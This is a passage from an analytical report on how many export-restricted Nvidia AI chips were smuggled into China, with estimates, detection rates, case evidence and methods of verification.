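The three estimates agree closely on chips, but they are not fully independent. Both later estimates reuse parts of Grunewald and Fist's work, and Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's Zakaria all commented on the new report before publication. The diversion-side estimate is the main independent element, and its total is closer to ChinaTalk's than the blended figure is.

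### What has changed since April 2026

Epoch AI had not revised its 660,000 figure as of late November 2026. Its publication list, *Geopolitics of AI*, includes later work on trade data and chip imports but no new smuggling total. On 30 April, the group added the estimates to its data on who owns the world's AI chips, which had previously left out smuggled chips, according to its *Changelog*. In September, Juniewicz used customs records as a partial check in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

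In November, Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* credited Epoch AI with estimating that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes to hide their destination. That is more than four times Epoch AI's published median of 466,000 chips and nearly twice the top of its interval. The most likely explanation is that the figure mistakenly includes legal purchases, since the 466,000 smuggled chips and the roughly 1.5 million H20s that Chinese buyers acquired legally add up to just under two million.

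The evidence behind some of the inputs has changed, however, most importantly for Megaspeed. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia now says it visited further Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the company's chips, without saying how many it found in those warehouses. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia had told American officials it visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. The hand calculation for the diversion side drops from 606,000 to about 430,000 H100e if none of the 50,000 chips went to China, and rises to about 780,000 if all of them did.

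New cases have also come to light. The Earthmade indictment covers perhaps 8,500 H100e. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that Taiwanese authorities allege 74 B300 servers reached China. That would be about 590 chips, or 1,500 H100e at the B200's rating. Scaling both cases by 3.2 would add some 32,000 H100e, about 5% of the central estimate. But the detection rate already allows for cases that had not been found, so a researcher could also leave the total unchanged and conclude that the public now knows a larger share of it. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that Malaysian customs seized 102 servers in June and October, but these would not count because they never reached China.

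A recent allegation by The Information is too large to account for in this way. It describes a network that moved about 240,000 H100s, H200s and A100s into China, in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. Grunewald notes that the account comes from two people who know Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, and that it may overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases. Reuters could not verify it. The value is $31,250 per chip, the same price Epoch AI used for Company-1, so the chip count may have been calculated from the dollar value rather than counted directly.

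If the allegation is right, the chips arrived by the end of 2025 and none of them are on the existing list, the known cases would amount to as much as 340,000 H100e, even after the 20% discount for accuracy. That is more than the 290,000 at the bottom of the published interval. Keeping the central estimate at 660,000 would require a detection rate of about 50%, twice the model's rate. The allegation would also weaken the case for a high Blackwell share, because the chips in this network were Hoppers and A100s, with no mention of Blackwells.

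The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, but it did not publish a chip count. Tom's Hardware interprets this as the rated power of the chips alone and converts it into 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. On that reading, SemiAnalysis's estimate is three to five times as large as Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips, which would draw between 330 and 470 megawatts.

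The gap shrinks if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling and other equipment. A whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The hardware would then be about 1.1 million H100e if it were all H200s and 1.9 million if it were all B200s. The upper end of the April interval falls within that range. SemiAnalysis may also be counting chips that arrived during 2026.

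## How wide are the error bars, and what makes them so wide?

Epoch AI's interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, a factor of about five and a half. Most of that width comes from how much the average Chinese dealer sells, which dominates the uncertainty on the resale side, and the detection rate, which dominates it on the diversion side. Nobody can observe either quantity, but the detection rate is easier to argue about because prosecutors and reporters keep adding cases.

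### What the detection rate does to the total

The table divides 152,000 H100e by a range of detection rates. That figure is what remains in the hand calculation after the discounts for non-arrival and false allegations.

| Share of smuggling made public | Total smuggled (H100e) | Still hidden (H100e) | Hidden schemes the size of Company-1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 1.4 million | 16 |
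| 25% | 610,000 | 460,000 | 5 |
| 60% | 250,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 38,000 | less than half of one |

In the last column, Company-1, Supermicro's customer, accounts for 85,000 H100e after both discounts. At a 10% detection rate, prosecutors and reporters would have missed sixteen more operations of that size, or many more small ones. At 80%, the list would already include nearly all significant smuggling.

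The next table repeats the hand calculation with each of Epoch AI's two published ranges for the rate. It adds the uncertainty about arrivals and accuracy as for the vendors, by summing the squares of the logarithms.

| Detection rate | Median rate | Diversion estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 60% | 24.5% | 620,000 | 230,000 to 1.65 million |
| 10% to 80% | 28% | 540,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
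| Published result | | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |

The median and the interval match the wider range, so the simulation probably used it. With that range, the detection rate accounts for about seven eighths of the spread on the diversion side. If the rate were known to be exactly 28%, the diversion interval would shrink to between 360,000 and 800,000.

The final interval would shrink much less, from 290,000–1.5 million to about 320,000–1.2 million in the hand-made blend of the two sides. The resale estimate doesn't use a detection rate, so it would be as uncertain as before.

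### Is smuggling chips like evading tax?

Epoch AI bases its 25% detection rate partly on research on tax evasion, because it considers chip smuggling partly a financial crime. Investigators can read the invoices, bank transfers and shipping papers years later. Using 33%, the rate it cites for corporate fraud, would lower the hand-calculated diversion estimate from 606,000 to about 460,000.

The analogy is weak for measuring the rate. A tax agency can audit randomly chosen returns to see how much evasion its ordinary audits miss, but nobody can inspect a random sample of the GPUs in Chinese data centres.

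Some features of the chip trade suggest a rate below 25%. Taxpayers don't choose their auditors, but Nvidia and Supermicro often leave checks on buyers to local sales staff, who have an incentive to sell, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. Prosecutors have also accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. In the Taiwanese case over Supermicro servers, prosecutors describe a senior Nvidia manager as the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

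Corporate fraud often comes out because an insider reports it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pays for such reports. In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist were still urging Congress to create a similar reward for reporting export violations. They put BIS's yearly budget for enforcing export controls at $55 million, less than half of the roughly $140 million that smugglers probably made on three reported deals. They note that China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. That history is a closer parallel than tax evasion, but there is no percentage for it.

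Other features suggest a higher detection rate. A press report counts as detection in this model, even if no authority acts on it. The model also uses the share of smuggled computing power that has become public, which can be much higher than the share of smugglers found. If investigators found half of the large schemes and a tenth of the small ones, and the large schemes carried four fifths of the chips, they would have found 42% of the chips while missing most of the smugglers.

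Famous companies also attract more scrutiny. Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026) reports that the Singapore fraud case surfaced after American investigators asked whether DeepSeek had evaded the chip rules through other countries, although Singapore's authorities trace it to an anonymous complaint. A provincial data centre is less likely to attract such an inquiry, so the known cases may be a poor sample of the trade.

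### Two cases carry most of the list

Supermicro and Megaspeed make up about nine tenths of Epoch AI's list. The evidence for Supermicro is an indictment with a guilty plea, while the evidence for Megaspeed is a difference between two counts. The table shows the estimate recomputed without each of them. The blended column scales the published diversion median by the same proportion and combines it with the unchanged resale estimate, giving diversion 60% of the weight.

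| Change to the list | Diversion by hand (H100e) | Blended estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 606,000 | 660,000 |
| Megaspeed removed | 430,000 | 560,000 |
| Company-1 counted at $510 million only | 360,000 | 520,000 |
| Company-1 removed | 270,000 | 460,000 |
| Both removed | 90,000 | 340,000 |

Even with both cases removed, the blended estimate stays above 300,000, because the resale estimate relies on reporters' accounts of dealers and doesn't use the list. Removing the cases therefore changes the blended estimate less than the diversion estimate, but much of that stability comes from guesses about how many chips a shop in Shenzhen sells.

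This method would have put the diversion side at about 270,000 H100e before prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment, and at 606,000 afterwards. ChinaTalk's 2025 median rose only 30% on the same news. Dividing known cases by a fixed rate means counting every big discovery as evidence of three more like it, when it could equally be evidence that investigators have become better at finding them.

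Chance matters a lot when a few large schemes account for most of the smuggling. Suppose there are eight schemes of equal size, each with a one-in-four chance of becoming public. On average two will, and dividing two by 25% gives the correct total of eight. But often more or fewer than two become public, which makes the estimate too high or too low.

| Schemes found | Probability | Estimated number of schemes |
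|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 4 |
| 2 | 31% | 8 |
| 3 | 21% | 12 |
| 4 or more | 11% | 16 or more |

In this example, the estimate is off by at least half about seven times in ten, even though the detection rate is exactly right. Epoch AI's wide range for the rate may be meant to allow for this kind of chance variation, since it describes the share that actually became public, not each scheme's odds of detection. If it was meant only to cover uncertainty about those odds, the published interval is too narrow.

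### The same reports feed all three estimates

Grunewald and Fist point out that six news outlets independently reported large-scale smuggling. However, the estimates based on that reporting are much less independent of one another.

| Evidence | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI, resale | Epoch AI, diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal's count of distributors | yes | through Grunewald and Fist | yes | no |
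| Large deals reported by the New York Times and The Information | yes | through Grunewald and Fist | yes | yes |
| The Financial Times' $1 billion | no | yes | yes | no |
| The Supermicro indictment | no | yes | no | yes |
| The Megaspeed gap | no | not mentioned | no | yes |

If the Journal's reporters overcounted dealers, all three totals are too high. The medians' agreement to within about 50% therefore adds little to the confidence that the underlying reports justify.

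Five cases appear in both of Epoch AI's lists, but they amount to only about 9,300 chips. The possible overlap with the Financial Times' sellers matters more, because an unknown part of their 44,000 H100e may be Company-1's servers. Epoch AI says it could not have separated those servers even with a full list of brands, because small resellers also smuggled Supermicro machines on their own. The overlap doesn't inflate the blended total, but the errors of the two sides may be linked.

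Double counting within the diversion list would inflate the diversion estimate. Li Ming's 5,600 chips might be among Megaspeed's, and the three brokers who told reporters about deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips may have bought them from a company that is also on the list. If all 14,800 of these chips were duplicates, removing them would lower the estimate by about 47,000 H100e, or 8%, which is much less than the effect of the detection rate.

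### Three ways to combine two estimates

The published interval also depends on how Epoch AI combines its two sides. The table shows the result recomputed under other assumptions, with both sides treated as lognormal with their published medians and ranges.

| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging draws, errors unrelated (published) | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
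| Averaging draws, errors half correlated | 630,000 | 240,000 to 1.7 million |
| Averaging draws, errors perfectly linked | 600,000 | 200,000 to 1.9 million |
| Equal mixture of the two sides | 600,000 | 200,000 to 1.9 million |
| Treating the sides as independent evidence | 600,000 | 270,000 to 1.3 million |

If one run draws 200,000 for diversion and 2 million for resale, averaging them with 60% of the weight on diversion gives 920,000, a middle value that matches neither estimate. This method treats the two estimates as measurements of the same quantity whose errors partly cancel, which works if the errors are independent.

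The mixture randomly picks one method's estimate in each run, so this run would record either 200,000 or 2 million. It suits a researcher who thinks one of the two methods is sound but can't tell which. Because a high estimate from one method never offsets a low estimate from the other, the interval stays about as wide as the two it came from.

Instead, treating the two sides as independent evidence gives the narrowest interval. Both count the same chips, so a total that is plausible on only one side gets little weight. This approach requires both methods to be sound and their errors to be unrelated.

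Because the two sides share so much reporting, the fairest range probably lies between the published interval and the mixture's, with a low end of 200,000 to 250,000. The mixture barely changes the middle of the estimate but widens the tails. It gives a 14% chance that the total is below 290,000 and an 8% chance that it is above 1.6 million, so the published 90% interval would contain the true number only about 77% of the time. The chance of a total under 300,000, which Epoch AI thinks almost impossible, would be about 15%.

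### What has surfaced since April 2026

Pre-2026 shipments found since Epoch AI published its estimate offer a rough test of the detection rate. If the rate is low, many smuggled GPUs went undetected, and some of them should be discovered later.

| Revealed since April 2026 | Chips | H100e | Arrived by the end of 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthmade indictment | about 8,500 | about 8,500 | yes, as alleged |
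| Taiwanese indictment, 74 servers | about 590 | about 1,500 | dates not public |
| Hardware pledged for loans in Shanghai | perhaps 1,100 to 1,600 | about 1,500 or more | some of it |
| The Information's report of a smuggling network | 240,000 | up to 240,000 | unclear, and unverified |

Accounts of the Taiwanese case differ on its size. China Economic Review, summarising the Financial Times, describes a scheme involving 130 servers, while GZERO Media reports that 74 servers, worth about $40 million, were smuggled into China. The difference of 56 is close to the 50 servers that investigators seized in May, so the larger figure probably includes servers that never reached China.

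The Shanghai row is a guess based on the size of the loans. Three companies connected with the Yangtze River Delta Project borrowed a total of 386 million yuan, about $56 million, according to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. If the loans roughly matched the value of the hardware, they would buy 1,100 to 1,600 chips at $35,000 to $50,000 each. It is unclear whether one company's Hopper servers had US approval.

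Excluding The Information's allegation, the discoveries total about 11,500 H100e, or 9,000 after the 20% discount for accuracy. At the central estimate of 660,000, about 508,000 H100e were still hidden in April. Seven months of prosecutions and reporting have uncovered less than 2% of those.

That pace, about 1,300 H100e a month since April, is slow, but so was the earlier pace without the two largest cases. The other ten cases on the list total about 22,000 H100e after the same discount. They became public over the 21 months from July 2024, at roughly 1,100 H100e a month.

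The steady rate of new finds is hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 80%. At that rate, only about 38,000 H100e would have been left to find in April. The 9,000 H100e found since then would be about a quarter of that, so new finds should be slowing. They aren't, but that could be partly because US investigators have worked harder since the Megaspeed affair became a political scandal. This test can't distinguish a detection rate of 10% from one of 25%, because 9,000 H100e is a tiny share of the undetected stock in either case.

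Investigations also take time. The table shows the gap between the last shipment, purchase or payment described in each American case and the day the case became public.

| Case | Last known activity | Made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | May 2025 | December 2025 | 7 months |
| Janford Realtor | January 2025 | November 2025 | 10 months |
| Supermicro's $510 million | May 2025 | March 2026 | 10 months |
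| ALX Solutions | July 2024 | August 2025 | 13 months |
| Earthmade | October 2024 | October 2026 | 24 months |

If that pattern holds, cases about shipments from the second half of 2025 would emerge between early 2026 and late 2027. Epoch AI lists unannounced investigations among its uncertainties and mentions the long gap between BIS's hold on Company-1's orders and the indictment. But it uses the same detection rate for both years, even though public knowledge of 2025 is probably less complete.

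Earthmade's sales can also be used to check the 2023 forecasts. The company received $176 million of the alleged $300 million in the first ten months of 2024, according to Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. If the other $124 million was for servers shipped in 2023, Earthmade alone sent about 3,500 GPUs to China that year. With the roughly 800 GPUs that ALX's 2023 invoice would cover, two Californian companies would account for about 4,300, close to the top of Grunewald and Aird's 95% interval of 25 to 5,000 chips for the whole trade in 2023. Some of the $124 million may instead have been for late 2024, but either way it would barely change a total of 660,000.

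The Information's allegation would change the estimate far more. Even after the accuracy discount, its 240,000 chips come to about twenty times everything else found since April. Some of them may be Megaspeed's, but if Nvidia located 86,000 of the 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed imported, the overlap is at most 50,000, about a fifth of the alleged total.

If the report is true, either about half of all smuggling is now public, or the detection rate is 25% and the diversion estimate rises to about 1.4 million H100e. The model can't be used to tell which is right, because its detection rate is an assumption that new cases don't update.

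### Arguments that the totals are too high

For years Nvidia's position implied a figure near zero. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Huang told reporters in Taiwan in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. In the same article, Grunewald replied that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into data-centre racks. Huang also once argued that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle. The rack pledged as collateral in Shanghai is a direct counterexample, and GZERO Media reports that the Taiwanese group allegedly used forklifts and shipping containers.

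Huang dropped that position at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). He blamed the supply chain, saying the chips leak out through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times. He gave no quantity in the press accounts, so Nvidia and the researchers now disagree about the scale of the smuggling.

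Nvidia still argues that smuggling makes little economic sense because it will not service smuggled systems. In March 2026 it called diversion "a losing proposition across the board", according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). The lack of service should lower what buyers are willing to pay and may deter the most cautious firms. But ChinaTalk notes that it is unclear how hard Nvidia hardware is for other engineers to repair. By late 2026, Chinese buyers faced prices several times the American level, which suggests that supply was limiting smuggling more than demand was by then.

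The other argument for a lower total is that Megaspeed may not have diverted its missing chips. Huang testified that he did not believe it had. The Commerce Department's blacklisting doesn't contradict him, because it covers companies at risk of "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, and that could include a company that has never smuggled anything. Even if Megaspeed were completely cleared, the blended estimate would still be about 560,000 H100e, because the model already counts only half of the company's missing chips on average.

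### Arguments that the totals are too low

Gregory Allen, founder of the analysis firm Decision Tree Research, has argued that the trade is larger. He told Congress in 2025 that the eight H100 networks The Information had described were still active and getting better at avoiding detection. Six of them are missing from Epoch AI's list. If each of those six moved 2,000 chips, about what $100 million bought at the time, they would add 12,000 H100e to the known cases and, after scaling, about 38,000 to the diversion estimate. That 6% increase is well inside the interval.

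Allen's account of Nvidia's vigilance is more relevant to the detection rate. NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) reports that when he met the company's export-control executives in 2025, they acknowledged that they had not read news reports about how smugglers got around their safeguards. If the company best placed to spot suspicious orders wasn't following those reports, a large share of the trade could have gone unnoticed.

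Allen also told NPR that billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China, and The Straits Times reports that US officials believe the same. Neither claim is evidence for a higher total, because "billions" fits both low and high estimates. At the server prices in the criminal cases, 100,000 chips would be worth more than $3 billion and Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips about $15 billion.

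## Is there any direct count to check the estimates against?

No government, company or research group has counted the smuggled chips directly. The estimates draw on dealers' claims and criminal cases. Other evidence comes from Nvidia's accounts, customs records, Chinese procurement contracts, a security firm's search of a Chinese telecoms network, and US officials' statements to reporters. Most of this other evidence covers a tiny part of the trade, and its largest numbers measure something other than smuggling.

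### Billing through Singapore

Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 attributes 18% of its revenue, about $23.7 billion, to Singapore. Singapore has far too few data centres to use that much hardware, so people often cite the figure as evidence of smuggling. At $35,000 per GPU, $23.7 billion would buy about 680,000 chips, which happens to be close to Epoch AI's total in H100 equivalents.

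The 18% figure is based on where Nvidia sent its invoices. Many customers buy through a Singapore office and have the hardware delivered elsewhere. According to the same annual report, shipments to Singapore were below 2% of revenue, or at most $2.6 billion. Most of the other hardware billed to Singapore went to other countries, and the billing data doesn't show whether it stayed there.

Billing can also hide a Chinese buyer. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* describes RiCloud AI, a San Jose data-centre company with a Chinese-owned parent. Nvidia records RiCloud's purchases as American sales. Some similar companies have leased or sold their chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

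### Customs records

Customs records at least cover goods that were actually shipped. In the first quarter of 2025, Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of GPUs to Malaysia, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. That is roughly 100,000 chips at $35,000 each. Shipments more than tripled between February and March. Smugglers may account for some of the rush, but lawful buyers had the same reason to hurry, because Washington had announced restrictions due to begin in May.

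Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Import figures like these set an upper limit on how many chips smugglers could have moved through a country. Getting a count would require subtracting the chips still in local data centres, the method that produced the 50,000-chip gap at Megaspeed.

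Juniewicz's September analysis for Epoch AI found trade data consistent with $3 billion of chips being smuggled to China through Malaysia. That would be about 86,000 to 96,000 chips, or roughly a fifth of Epoch's median estimate of 466,000 over two years. It is the only trade-based figure of the right order of magnitude, but it comes from the same team as the estimate it would check.

C4ADS looked for the second leg of the journey, into China, by searching trade data for the names of restricted chips, and found the 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million. The goods included A100s, H100s and GPUs built on the AD102, a design Nvidia also uses in gaming cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some had first gone from Taiwan to Vietnam, which has chip-testing plants that could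 plausibly explain the trip.

Two companies dominated the Hong Kong end of the route. One of them, Profit New Limited, traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, almost two thirds of the $13.4 million C4ADS found. That total depends on the accuracy of the smugglers' paperwork, and some high-value entries declared suspiciously round sums and gave no weight, freight or insurance costs.

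An earlier search by All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, found less, identifying six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. At least one of the routes it traced also ran through Vietnam, so C4ADS may have counted some of the same goods.

### Contracts and a network search

Chinese public institutions publish many of their tenders and contracts, and C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 such documents for its 2024 work with the New York Times. Its newer study found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million, or $30,000 each.

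The institutions often list GPUs inside large orders with many products and suppliers, and they buy through regional resellers that Nvidia has not authorised, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*. It is also hard to infer smuggling from a contract. For example, a state-run telecoms research institute ordered four A100s, and Shanghai Maritime University asked for two A800s in a tender it had not yet awarded. Chinese firms could once buy both models lawfully, so the resellers may have had old stock.

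Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, reviewed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies involved in supplying Nvidia chips, including H100s, which Nvidia never officially sold in China. The records are good evidence that the trade reaches the armed forces. But the study counts documents and companies, not chips, and one notice can cover a single card or a whole cluster.

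The most direct trace is 32 B300s that Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned operator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* (2026). Lava found them through an Nvidia tool that data centres install to monitor server health. Operators sometimes leave the tool reachable from outside, and it doesn't always require a password. Washington has never allowed sales of the B300 to China, so the chips cannot be left over from earlier legal sales there. But Lava could not establish where the chips physically were, and a network can extend to machines in another country.

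The table converts the dollar figures to chip counts using prices from $10,000 per chip, the usual American price of an A100 in 2024, to $35,000, the price of an H100 including its share of a server.

| Trace | Period | Found | Chips, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS, trade records | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments, $13.4 million | 400 to 1,300 |
| C4ADS, contracts | July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 chips | 56 |
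| All Eyes on Wagner, trade records | published May 2025 | six shipments, $642,060 | 20 to 60 |
| Lava, network search | reported October 2026 | 32 B300s | 32 |

Even with no overlap, these counts total fewer than 1,500 chips, about 0.3% of Epoch AI's median. That isn't evidence against the median, because nobody knows what share of the trade such searches can detect. C4ADS's trade records would cover 2% to 7% of the chips if smugglers had moved 20,000 in all, and 0.1% to 0.3% if they had moved 466,000. Either share is believable when smugglers label GPUs as tea, toys or adapter modules. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume.

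These lists could be more useful for testing the detection rate. If a quarter of all smuggled chips are already publicly known, about a quarter of the chips on any independent and representative list should belong to a known case. Profit New and ELB International, the other big Hong Kong importer, don't seem to appear in any of the twelve cases Epoch AI used, which would suggest a rate below 25%. But one importer's imports on a single day account for most of the money, so this is close to a single observation. Smugglers who write "H100" on a customs form are also unlikely to be typical.

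### What US officials have estimated

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported plans for 39 data centres in western China that would use more than 115,000 Hopper chips. Tom's Hardware noted in its summary of the report that there was no direct proof that the chips had arrived or soon would. The plans show what Chinese operators wanted, or what they wanted investors and local governments to believe they could get. According to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, Nvidia replied that asking for restricted GPUs online is very different from building a working data centre.

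The figure of 25,000 smuggled chips comes from the same Bloomberg story. RCR Wireless attributes it to US officials, and Tom's Hardware more specifically to two senior Biden administration officials, so it was probably never an agency's formal estimate. Those officials had left government that January, so their number presumably describes the trade up to about the end of 2024. It is well below 66,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval for that year, but inside the much wider interval from Grunewald and Fist's model.

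Later cases make the officials' estimate of 25,000 chips look low. The three large deals that brokers and a vendor described to reporters total 9,200 chips, and the Earthmade indictment adds about 8,500. The servers in the first Singapore charges would bring the total above 25,000 if they went to China, which prosecutors have not shown. This count includes only cases that became public, while the officials were estimating the whole trade.

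People familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg in 2025 that they doubted any organised network could supply 100,000 restricted chips to one country. Prosecutors now allege that a single Supermicro customer, Company-1, sent China most of the chips it bought, which Epoch AI estimates at 80,000.

By October 2026, US officials had changed their view and believed that China had already smuggled in at least 115,000 chips, Engadget reports, citing Bloomberg's sources. Because this figure is only a minimum, it is compatible with all three research teams' medians. It may not be independent of those estimates, since officials read the same indictments and think-tank papers.

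Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, has said his agency catches significant smuggling but worries that this is "just the tip of the iceberg". *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, an advocacy paper from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes the remark. It is consistent with a low detection rate, but Kessler did not give a number.

### How Nvidia's position changed

Nvidia knows how many chips it has made and who it sold them to, so its denials had some credibility. In May 2025, Jensen Huang made his argument about the size of the systems to members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in a closed meeting, and added that nobody would risk losing access to Nvidia's parts and repairs, according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times. That spring, four Nvidia executives briefed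 Gregory Allen on their checks and, he says, claimed to have a system "that made smuggling impossible". By then, Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers.

Nvidia argued that smuggling should not happen but offered no count of chips to support this. About three dozen of its 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance.

Nvidia's wording changed as the cases accumulated. In December 2025, after prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, a spokesperson said Nvidia would keep working to ensure that "second-hand smuggling does not occur" (Savov, *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*). In October 2026, responding to Lava's discovery, the company acknowledged some diversion but called it "insignificant", at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases".

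Nvidia did not say what the half a percent is a share of. If it is a share of the "tens of millions" of GPUs in service that the same statement mentions, and we assume 20 million, then about 100,000 chips would have reached court. Dividing that by Epoch AI's 25% detection rate gives 400,000, not far from the median of 466,000. Nvidia's "drop in the bucket" may therefore be the same quantity as the researchers' totals, expressed as a share of world sales instead of a number of chips.

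At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang accepted that smuggling occurs and spoke of "sources of leakages" between Nvidia and the final customer. Nvidia's sales records do not reliably show those leaks. The New York Times found shipping records showing that Megaspeed received more than $800 million of hardware with Nvidia chips in the eight months after July 2025, although Nvidia had blocked sales to it. That is about 23,000 chips at Megaspeed's usual import price, so late arrivals may explain more of the 50,000-chip gap than the sales block would suggest.

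### Counting by inspection

An end-use check shows whether one buyer still has its servers. To estimate how many have gone missing overall, BIS would need to check servers picked at random from a full list of sales.

If inspectors looked for 400 randomly chosen servers in Malaysia and could not find 40 of them, the estimated missing share would be 10%, with a 90% interval of about 7.5% to 12.5%. The top of that interval is 1.7 times the bottom, compared with more than five times for Epoch AI's interval. The real interval would be wider, because a front company's servers all disappear together, so 400 servers from 20 buyers provide much less information than 400 from separate buyers. Even so, investigators could learn more from a modest random sample than from several more indictments. The sample would still miss chips like Hsu's, which left the United States under a false description and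 were never supposed to be in Malaysia.

BIS, which had one officer for the whole region in 2025, is a long way from being able to do this. According to *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times that relies on unnamed sources, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Kessler in late summer 2025 to ask about the Megaspeed inquiry. After the call, BIS staff had to send all their requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval, a rule the report says applied to no other company. BIS responded that it enforces the controls "strictly by the book" and that enforcement is at a record high.

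### Counting by compulsory reports

After Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, the manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that it had first shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, which it did not name, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A serial number was enough to identify the first buyer, but no public record shows who had the servers next. If every owner had to report each resale, investigators could trace a machine to the last owner who reported honestly, and the number of servers with no current owner on record would be a rough count of those diverted.

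Malaysia is moving partway towards this. Its trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose its corporate customers, and data centres there will have to report their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use is the more useful figure because it is harder to fake. At about 10 kilowatts per server, a company that reports 1,000 servers but uses one megawatt is running at most about a tenth of them at full load. Some of the rest may be idle or still in boxes, but inspectors could use gaps like this to decide which sites to visit first.

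McGuire wants the United States to at least be able to see any purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars, anywhere in the world. That would catch a buyer like Company-1 but miss brokers like Jiang, who keep their orders small on purpose.

### Counting by location

Location verification would have the chip report where it is. In one version, ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the reply. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far it can be from the server.

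Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, or about 200 km in optical fibre. Because the message has to travel both ways, each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 150 km, and about 100 km in practice. The table applies this limit to a server in Singapore.

| Reply time | Farthest the chip could be, by fibre | Absolute limit | Could it be in Shenzhen, 2,600 km away? |
|---|---|---|---|
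| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km | no |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | no |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | yes |

A chip in Johor, just across the strait, could easily reply within two milliseconds. Indirect cables and busy networks add delay, so a chip can look farther away than it is. A slow reply is therefore inconclusive, but a smuggler in Shenzhen cannot make a chip reply faster than the speed of light allows.

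The method is weaker near China's borders. Hanoi is less than 150 km from Chinese territory, so a chip there would have to respond to a local server in under a millisecond to prove that it was still in Vietnam. A smuggler who extracted the secret key could also defeat the method by leaving a computer in Malaysia to respond in place of the missing chip. A chip that never connects to the internet can't respond, whether it is in a smuggler's warehouse, a secure laboratory or a scrap heap. The number of chips that don't respond would give an upper limit on diversion, which inspectors could reduce by visiting the places where those chips should be.

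Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does some of this. It uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" companies (specialist firms that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software. It covers just over 100,000 GPUs so far, about half a percent of 20 million.

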